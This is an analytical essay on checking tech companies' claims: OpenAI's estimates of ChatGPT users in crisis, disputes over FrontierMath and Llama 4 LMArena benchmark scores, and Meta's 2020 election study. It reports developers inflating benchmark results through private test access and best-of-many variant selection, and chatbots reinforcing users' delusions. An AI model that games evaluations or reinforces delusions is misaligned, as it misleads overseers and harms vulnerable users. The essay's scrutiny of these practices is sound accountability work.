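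The AI-graded tests use conversations that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly. This selection can make a newer model look better than it is if that model fails in other kinds of conversation. It probably does not fully explain the newer model's results, since GPT-5 Thinking, a slower related model, passed only 47% of a later version of the psychosis and mania test. OpenAI rightly warns that the failure rates on these tests do not describe ordinary use.

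Clinicians found the smallest improvements in all three areas, although they were comparing the update with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had already reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that August's GPT-5 was an improvement in mental health emergencies, so one would expect a comparison with GPT-4o to show a larger improvement. Differences in the conversations may explain some of this, but the clinicians' figures are the more cautious guide. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer from ChatGPT was desirable. OpenAI published no equivalent figure for how reliably anyone could tell which users were in distress.

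### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI cannot have people read billions of messages, so it relies on a detection system to flag conversations. The system's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.07% of users are in crisis, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among a million users, 700 are in crisis and the detector catches 560 of them. It also flags about 999 of the other 999,300. The total is 1,559, so the reported rate is about 0.16%, more than double the true one. Nearly two thirds of the flagged people are false alarms.

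Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the reported rate is the share of users the detector flags. In the example, the formula gives (0.00156 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), which is 0.0007, or 0.07%.

OpenAI published a rate of 0.07% but not the sensitivity or specificity of its detection system. It also did not say whether it had corrected the rate for detection errors. In a footnote, it acknowledges that the system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of true cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. If the 0.07% is uncorrected, the number of people truly in crisis among 800 million users depends heavily on the system's sensitivity and specificity.

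| Share of other users wrongly flagged | If the detector catches 80% of cases | If the detector catches 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 0.01% | 600,000 | 960,000 |
| 0.05% | 200,000 | 320,000 |

The detector's false-alarm rate cannot be 0.1% here, because it would then flag about 0.1% of users even if nobody were in crisis, which is more than OpenAI reported. The rate must therefore be lower than in the example, but a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point is still enough to change the answer severalfold.

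Counting users instead of messages makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged. Heavy users would be more likely to appear distressed simply because they write more.

### Adler's criticism and OpenAI's later figures

Two weeks before the figures came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI and left in 2024, responded in a New York Times essay. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* reports that Adler called the new statistics a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had not compared them with rates from earlier months.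 He challenged the company to "Prove it." DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a condensed reprint of the essay, includes his proposal that OpenAI report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other safety data.

Georgetown Law (2025) added that OpenAI had neither described its method in detail nor committed to regular updates. OpenAI had itself warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. Asked about the number of people affected, the company acknowledged that even a small percentage is a meaningful number of users and said it took the issue seriously, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*. This response did not include the evidence of change that Adler had requested.

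Adler was right to ask for a comparison, but the reported prevalence of distress could fall without users being better off. If ChatGPT grew from 800 million to a billion users and the number in crisis stayed at 560,000, the share would fall from 0.07% to 0.056%. A better detector could also lower the reported rate. In the earlier example, halving the false alarms would reduce it from 0.16% to 0.11%. OpenAI would have to run the same detector on old and new conversations, and publish how often ChatGPT answered distressed users badly. The rate of bad answers would be a better measure of the model's safety, since OpenAI has much more control over the answers than over which users are in distress.

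Such figures can change quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the original post, reported that the August version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the emotional reliance test. Sixteen days later, its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 68.8% for the same version. OpenAI had said that the new tests might evolve, and presumably they had. The programmer Simon Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

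The later document also reported that GPT-5.1 Instant had a lower pass rate than October's GPT-5 on the psychosis and mania test, 88.3% against 94.4%. Early measurements in live traffic suggested a slight improvement, but with low statistical confidence because poor answers were very rare and the trial was small. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the worse score, but it described the live results only as better, worse or neutral, so readers could not judge the size of any change.

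In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week but gave no new estimates of how many were in distress. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used aggregated data to track general use over time, so the company can evidently publish trends without exposing conversations.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents an open test that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. The test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that their mix of topics does not match how often each topic comes up in ChatGPT. Outsiders can use the test to compare models, but not to update OpenAI's 0.07% figure.

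OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. According to the Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI found that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. To judge the reminder's effect, one would need to know how many similar chats end that soon without it.

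On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when its testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on teenage accounts. OpenAI replied that many of the tests may have finished before the parental controls became active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none produced a timely alert. The tests used little more than a dozen accounts, which is enough to reveal a fault but too few to measure how common it is.

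### Evidence from the courts

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records it would not publish. At least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o had been filed by October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, and a court has coordinated several mental health cases into one proceeding in California. In one suit, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after asking ChatGPT for help, allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and told the model not to change the subject or end the conversation when users discussed self-harm.

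These are allegations, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment while the facts emerge in court. Transcripts from such cases can show in detail how ChatGPT answered one person, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because people don't sue over conversations that went well. Internal records of the detector's errors would be more useful for checking the 0.07% figure.

### Privacy and ways round it

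It would be wrong to demand that OpenAI publish the raw data, even with names removed. Waymo can publish a record of every crash without revealing anything intimate about its passengers, but a conversation about suicide may mention an illness, a marriage and an employer, which may be enough to identify the person who wrote it. OpenAI calls ChatGPT conversations "uniquely private" and gives this as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expected researchers to read what they wrote.

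Users can donate their own conversations to researchers. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes research on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, which suggested that the person and the chatbot both contribute to a delusion. The research relied in part on the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes. Researchers can read donated conversations in full, but the people who donate them have usually been harmed, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such harm is among all users.

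A developer can also send outsiders a summary. In 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, tested 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns to make the simulated users more realistic. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce published the transcripts, a dataset on real mental health use and a template of its agreements with the developers. These results are much better evidence of improvement than OpenAI's percentages alone, because outsiders can regrade the answers. But many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the results don't measure how often the models reinforce delusions or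 mania among the public.

In the most ambitious approach, outsiders choose the questions and the analysis runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The studies covered work, emotions and productivity, but the same method could be used to study the prevalence of mental illness.

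Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. Software then sorted the answers into categories and dropped any category with too few people. The researchers received descriptions of the categories and the number of conversations in each, but not the conversations themselves. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

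The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, its own confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude. It redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the categories it reviewed for each group, and explained why each time. But Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the analysis and had the final say on what data to share.

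The privacy protection made mistakes hard to find because nobody could read the conversations, so the groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. People use WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if it has to name one, so the results will overstate harm. This would create the same false-alarm problem when measuring rare crises.

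OpenAI could address part of that problem by letting a few outside clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations on its premises, under strict confidentiality. Its own reviewers already read some conversations that may involve threats to other people. In the earlier example, a sample of 500 flagged users would be enough to estimate the share of true cases at 36%, give or take about four percentage points. Multiplying the total number of flagged users by that share would give a minimum for the number of people in crisis.

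Finding the cases the detector missed would take far more reading, since a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain only one or two of them. Clinicians could instead test the detector on invented conversations, although these might be easier to recognise than real ones. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI to draw the samples fairly and run the agreed code. Meta's 2020 election study with outside academics had the same problem.

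## Benchmark scores in FrontierMath and Llama 4

Benchmark scores should be easier to check than OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users, because a benchmark is a fixed test that outsiders can run on any model they can use. But a hard test is expensive to build, and AI developers are the obvious source of funding. In two cases from 2024 and 2025, an outside body built the test, but the developer influenced the score in a way that most readers did not know about.

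### Who paid for FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. A program checks each model's final answer. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret so that developers could not train models on them, and it told contributors not to discuss them by email.

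OpenAI had paid for the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see every problem and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to show the questions to anyone else or to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

Epoch asked for permission to disclose its connection to OpenAI before the November launch. OpenAI gave permission shortly before December 20, when it announced its o3 model with a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, but did not mention who owned the problems or could see them. In January 2025 a contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and said that many contributors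 had not known about the connection.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch later clarified that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had told only some of them.

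Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Other commenters pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems. If it has the questions and answers, it can test many versions of a model during development and keep whatever changes raise the score, which gradually fits the model to the test.

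### The two scores for o3

OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models solved about 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch got about 10% in its own measurement, published on April 18, 2025. Fortune (2025) had already quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus calling OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

The gap has possible innocent explanations. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested an early version, said that the released versions were all smaller than the one it tested. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer on each problem. The problem set had also changed, from 180 to 290 problems.

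The new problem set probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If those 180 problems were all among the later 290, the December system would have scored 15.5% (45/290) even if it had failed every added problem. The model version and the amount of computing are more likely to explain the rest.

Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had openly attributed o3's 25% score to "aggressive" use of computing at test time. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, noted that the announcement contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the higher performance from the model. Both scores may well have been accurate, but the higher one made the news. The smaller o3-mini had a similar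 gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch's, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

These scores are now out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had a reported score of 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, which leaves almost no room to tell better models apart. Scores still vary with test conditions, however. OpenAI reported that the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the 62.7% result from the benchmark's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer.

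### Problems held back from OpenAI

Epoch's main safeguard is to withhold a set of material from OpenAI. Epoch was still preparing this set in January 2025, so nobody could use it to check o3's score when OpenAI announced the result. Glazer believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

By 2026, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it could see 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. If a model had benefited from this access, it would probably do worse on the material Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give the following results for two OpenAI models.

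| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch found no evidence of over-fitting in the first result, and neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the check is weak. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, a gap in the easier tiers would have to reach about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The Tier 4 results also suggest that the held-back problems may be easier. If so, the comparison could miss a real advantage on the others. Epoch could test for this by comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's, since the rival would have seen neither group.

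Epoch tested the Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) by typing in the problems and collecting the answers itself. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them, which protected the questions. The system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time, but its score was not comparable with others because Google put no limit on the system's computing, while Epoch's standard test stops a model after a million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

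Evaluators paid by a developer do not always publish favorable results. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and provided computing credits, but there was no confidentiality agreement. Epoch published a Tier 4 score of 2%, even though connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems and Epoch's rule generally counted such problems as wrong. A sponsor with editorial control would probably have asked for another run before publication.

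Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the problems had been public, more mathematicians could have checked them, but developers could also have trained on them.

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. Its FrontierMath pages now carry a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. For a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch offers any developer the programs that check solutions, for a fee, on equal terms and with no exclusive deals, according to its *FrontierMath* page. This is better because no developer can practise on a test that its rivals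 can't see. However, OpenAI still has exclusive access to much of FrontierMath under the original contract.

### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena converts millions of these votes into scores. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer it about 64% of the time. The developer chooses which model to enter but doesn't write the requests or grade the answers.

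In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that one of them, Maverick, appeared to rank second on LMArena, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had entered a special version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it had tuned for conversation. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, and The Decoder (2025) found that this version gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd, below several older models, according to a post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

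Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges, despite its headline, that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. LMArena said in a statement, quoted at length by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the rules was not what LMArena expected. LMArena then tightened the rules. Despite the label, few people who saw the model in second place would have guessed that it was not the one on offer.

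In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is a broader allegation than the one about LMArena, because it suggests that no single model achieved all the published scores. LeCun was leaving to start a company and had some reason to distance himself from a failure, but his account is consistent with what outsiders had already found on LMArena.

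### Publishing the best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of LMArena's contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased variants that Meta had tested before launching Llama 4. Google had tested ten. LMArena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could enter many variants and release the one that did best.

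This inflates the score even if the variants are all equally good. Each variant's score will differ from its true value by chance, because it depends on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. A score has about a 2.3% chance of being at least two standard errors too high, so the chance that this happens to at least one of 27 variants is

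1 − (1 − 0.023)^27 ≈ 0.47

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. The best of two is 0.56 too high, and the best of ten is 1.54 too high. The developer gains this without improving anything or falsifying any individual score.

Singh and colleagues tried this on LMArena by entering two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

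LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can pick from noisy scores benefits from this noise. LMArena calculated a smaller boost of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible because more votes reduce the standard error.

LMArena had a stronger case against the paper's simulations. Singh and colleagues wrote in one place that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. With a standard error of 11, testing ten equally good variants would add only about 17. The simulated variants must therefore have differed a lot in quality, and LMArena complained that the amount of variation was arbitrary.

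Real variants do differ, however. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a developer find its best model. I agree, provided that the developer then releases that model and its competitors have the same opportunity. Meta did not meet the first condition with Maverick. The model's fall from second to 32nd looks far too large to be explained by chance selection alone.

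The two sides disagree about the second condition. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many as capacity allowed, and that it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine. It also promised to state this explicitly in a future policy, so the old one was probably not clear enough.

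Most of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on LMArena. They disclose this, and say they began investigating after LMArena seemed to show one of their models to voters less often than rival models. Their interest is a reason to be careful with their account of who received favours, but not to doubt the selection effect, which anyone can calculate.

Developers also get data from these contests because they see what visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all LMArena's data. When they trained a model partly on such data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain among human voters could be quite different.

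Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, perhaps three. LMArena chose a milder remedy, which applies when a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel. It will mark the score as provisional until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes are free of the selection effect, but pooling them with the old ones would only reduce the bias. If the first 2,000 votes put a model 20 points too high, adding 2,000 new ones would still leave the score about 10 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the bias.

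## Meta's 2020 election study with outside academics

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside academics direct a study of how its platforms affected the American presidential election. Meta's staff held the data, while the academics had the final say on the methods and the text. An independent observer followed the work for three years, so the public knows far more about this arrangement than about most partnerships between companies and researchers.

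### Who controlled what

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 other academics to join them. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that Meta did not pay the academics and had no authority to restrict their findings. Meta did fund the research, and the journalism magazine CJR puts the amount at $20 million. CJR also reports that the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago coordinated the project and helped collect the data.

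The academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Every paper had an outside academic as lead author. When the two sides disagreed about methods, the academics decided. Meta could object if a paper threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. Executives outside the research team were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication.

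Only Meta's staff could handle the records of individual users. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen as a Meta researcher ran it, but they could not analyse the data on their own computers. This was partly their own choice. Michael Wagner, the project's observer, told Hendrix in an interview (*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, 2023) that academics often get a platform's raw data by becoming its temporary employees. The 17 academics refused to do this because they wanted no financial tie to Meta, so they depended on Meta's staff to run the analyses.

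Control over the text may have been the outside academics' most valuable protection. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, alleged in written answers to the Senate that after a whistleblower's disclosures in 2021, company lawyers edited the results of almost every internal report Sattizahn published.

### What the experiments found

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 193,880 of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw an invitation agreed to take part. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some got a feed with the newest posts first, and the others kept the usual feed ranked by an algorithm. On Facebook, the newest-first feed contained over two thirds more content from untrustworthy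 sources but only about half as much uncivil content. Other experiments removed reshared posts or cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of these changes had a measurable effect on polarization, including affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side. A further experiment paid some of its 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one, and also found no significant effect on polarization. A separate analysis of 208 million users found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news on Facebook.

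Staying off Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary), with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.062. On its own, this result would just have been statistically significant, but it was not after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. A small effect is therefore quite possible despite the finding of "no significant effect", and it might grow over years of use.

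The project also published results less favorable to Meta. A 2025 preprint reported that people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook, by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression.

Outsiders could challenge some of the analysis without the raw data. In the study of 208 million users, the researchers argued that Facebook's ranking increased the separation between liberal and conservative audiences. Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, replied that this result depended on grouping links by website, which lumps together everything on a site as varied as YouTube. When links were analyzed by individual web page, ranking made no meaningful difference overall. Messing could make this argument because the researchers had published the analyses by website and by page. They answered that ranking increased separation in posts from users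 and Facebook pages but reduced it in posts from groups.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, attended more than 350 meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails and drafts. Wagner concluded in the journal *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had been independent only "by permission from Meta" and the project should not be a model for others.

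Meta limited the questions the academics could study. Some wanted to invent new features and test whether these made users less polarized or better informed, but Meta refused. The experiments could therefore show the effect of removing part of Facebook, but not whether a better design was possible.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers before the others. They had a good practical reason, since these experiments were the easiest to analyse, and the academics agreed. Wagner could not tell whether Meta also had a strategic motive. The order mattered because the first four papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook had not harmed politics. By May 2025, only six of the planned 16 or so papers had appeared in journals.

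One of Wagner's objections was that the academics did not always know what to ask for: "Simply put, researchers don't know what they don't know," Wagner wrote in a passage quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team had asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, one of its academics mentioned this regret to a Meta researcher, who replied that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which Meta was already providing to another team on the project. This may have been a misunderstanding. Wagner found that Meta's staff readily offered advice on methods.

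Andrew Guess, who led the feed study, disagreed about the project's value as a precedent. In a statement from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Guess called it "a successful model" that had produced credible evidence while protecting privacy. Both views are reasonable, since Wagner accepted that the academics could not have done this research without Meta. But few researchers could refuse company money as these academics did, because they needed their own funds to pay for assistants and a public relations firm. A company can also withdraw its permission. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) found no sign of a similar project for the 2024 election and quoted an earlier report that Meta had no plans to allow one.

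### A feed that changed during the experiment

Guess and colleagues ran their experiment from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Around the election on November 3, Facebook introduced 63 emergency measures, which it called "break-glass", partly to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. The measures changed the ranked feed the researchers used for comparison, and their paper did not report them.

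In a letter to *Science* (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sources to estimate the effects of the emergency measures. From November 3 to early March, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of that difference.

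For a rough estimate, suppose the share of untrustworthy content was 100 units in the newest-first feed and 59.1 in the ranked feed. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share without them would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78. The normal ranked feed would then have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, instead of the 41% less that the paper reported. If the measures took effect only on November 3, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days and reduced the average share by about 13%, so the corrected difference would be about 32%.

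Even this range is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from the original study, and they acknowledged that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the measures' effect. The dates of the measures are also unclear. Jackson (2024) notes in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that a leaked memo from congressional investigators describes only 12 of the 63. Facebook ended one of these, which demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, on November 30 and restored it after the January 6 attack on the Capitol. A later paper from the election project found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, so some measures may have taken effect earlier than Bagchi and colleagues assumed.

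The authors replied that their results applied only to the algorithm in use at the time and that their main conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. One of them, Neil Malhotra, had made the same point a year before the letter, in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. This is a fair defence of their conclusions, but readers could not learn from a general warning about other algorithms that this one had changed partway through the study.

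Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, said no correction was warranted but wrote an editorial to alert readers, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The letter also does little to challenge the findings on polarization, because Bagchi and colleagues had no data on what users believed.

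### The missing half of Facebook's users

An earlier data-sharing project had shown that outside researchers can receive flawed data when they can't inspect the original records. Facebook worked through an academic group called Social Science One to give researchers a large dataset on how people interacted with links. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American data left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect, roughly half of its American users. The group had sent the data to at least 110 researchers, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

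Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem. Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* reports that he compared the dataset with a public report Facebook released that August on its most widely viewed content, and found that the two did not match. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised. Megan Squire, one of the affected researchers, said some colleagues' projects were "completely destroyed".

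The error made Facebook look worse, yet the company's own staff had failed to notice it. An honest mistake can therefore distort research as badly as a self-serving one. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated one of their own studies with the corrected data, the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The missing users had clicked on less fake news than the others. Even 7% was too high for Facebook as a whole, because the dataset included only links with at least 100 public shares. A separate sample of internet users gave an estimate of 2.5%.

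### How Meta described the results

The academics' control over the papers did not extend to how Meta described them. When the first four appeared, Clegg wrote that they added to the research against the claims that the main features of Facebook and Instagram "alone" cause harmful affective polarization and that these features do much to change people's political attitudes. According to Platformer, Stroud told the Wall Street Journal that the papers' conclusions "don't support all of those statements".

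The word "alone" makes the first part of Clegg's claim easy to defend, since hardly any serious critic thinks social media is the only cause of polarization. The second part is too strong, because three-month experiments at the end of a bitter campaign, when most people had already made up their minds, provide little evidence about the effects of using Facebook for a decade.

Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. The academics also kept Meta's press office out of their discussions about how to present the findings. Meta could still interpret the results as it liked. In 2024 it claimed that the experiment on leaving the platforms again showed little impact on political attitudes. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the experiment's leaders, said the study could not settle whether social media causes polarization over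 the long run.

Like Meta, *Science* went beyond the evidence. It put the headline "Wired to Split" on its coverage and declined a request from Meta and outside researchers to add a question mark. A representative of the journal wrote to Meta that the company's algorithms were an important part of what keeps people divided. The study of 208 million users offers some evidence that ranking separates audiences, but the experiments had not shown that this separation changes anyone's attitudes.

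### What raw data would have fixed

Researchers with access to the original records could have caught the 2021 error by counting the users, and even a published total might have been enough. Access would probably also have prevented the confusion over network data, because researchers could have looked through what Meta stored instead of asking whether the data existed.

Raw data would have only partly solved the problem that Bagchi and colleagues raised. Daily records might have revealed a drop in untrustworthy content in the comparison group, but the academics would have needed a dated list of changes to the feed to explain it. They would still not have known how the normal feed would have performed during the same weeks. To measure that, Meta would have had to keep some users on the normal feed and knowingly show them more election misinformation, which an ethics board might well have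 refused to approve.

Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while outsiders are studying it. They present no evidence that Meta did this, and the disputed election is enough to explain the emergency measures. Still, an analysis plan fixed in advance restricts only the analysts, and the company may even learn from it which measurements will matter. An AI developer that can update its model during an outside evaluation could exploit such a plan in the same way. A public log of changes would make this easier to detect.

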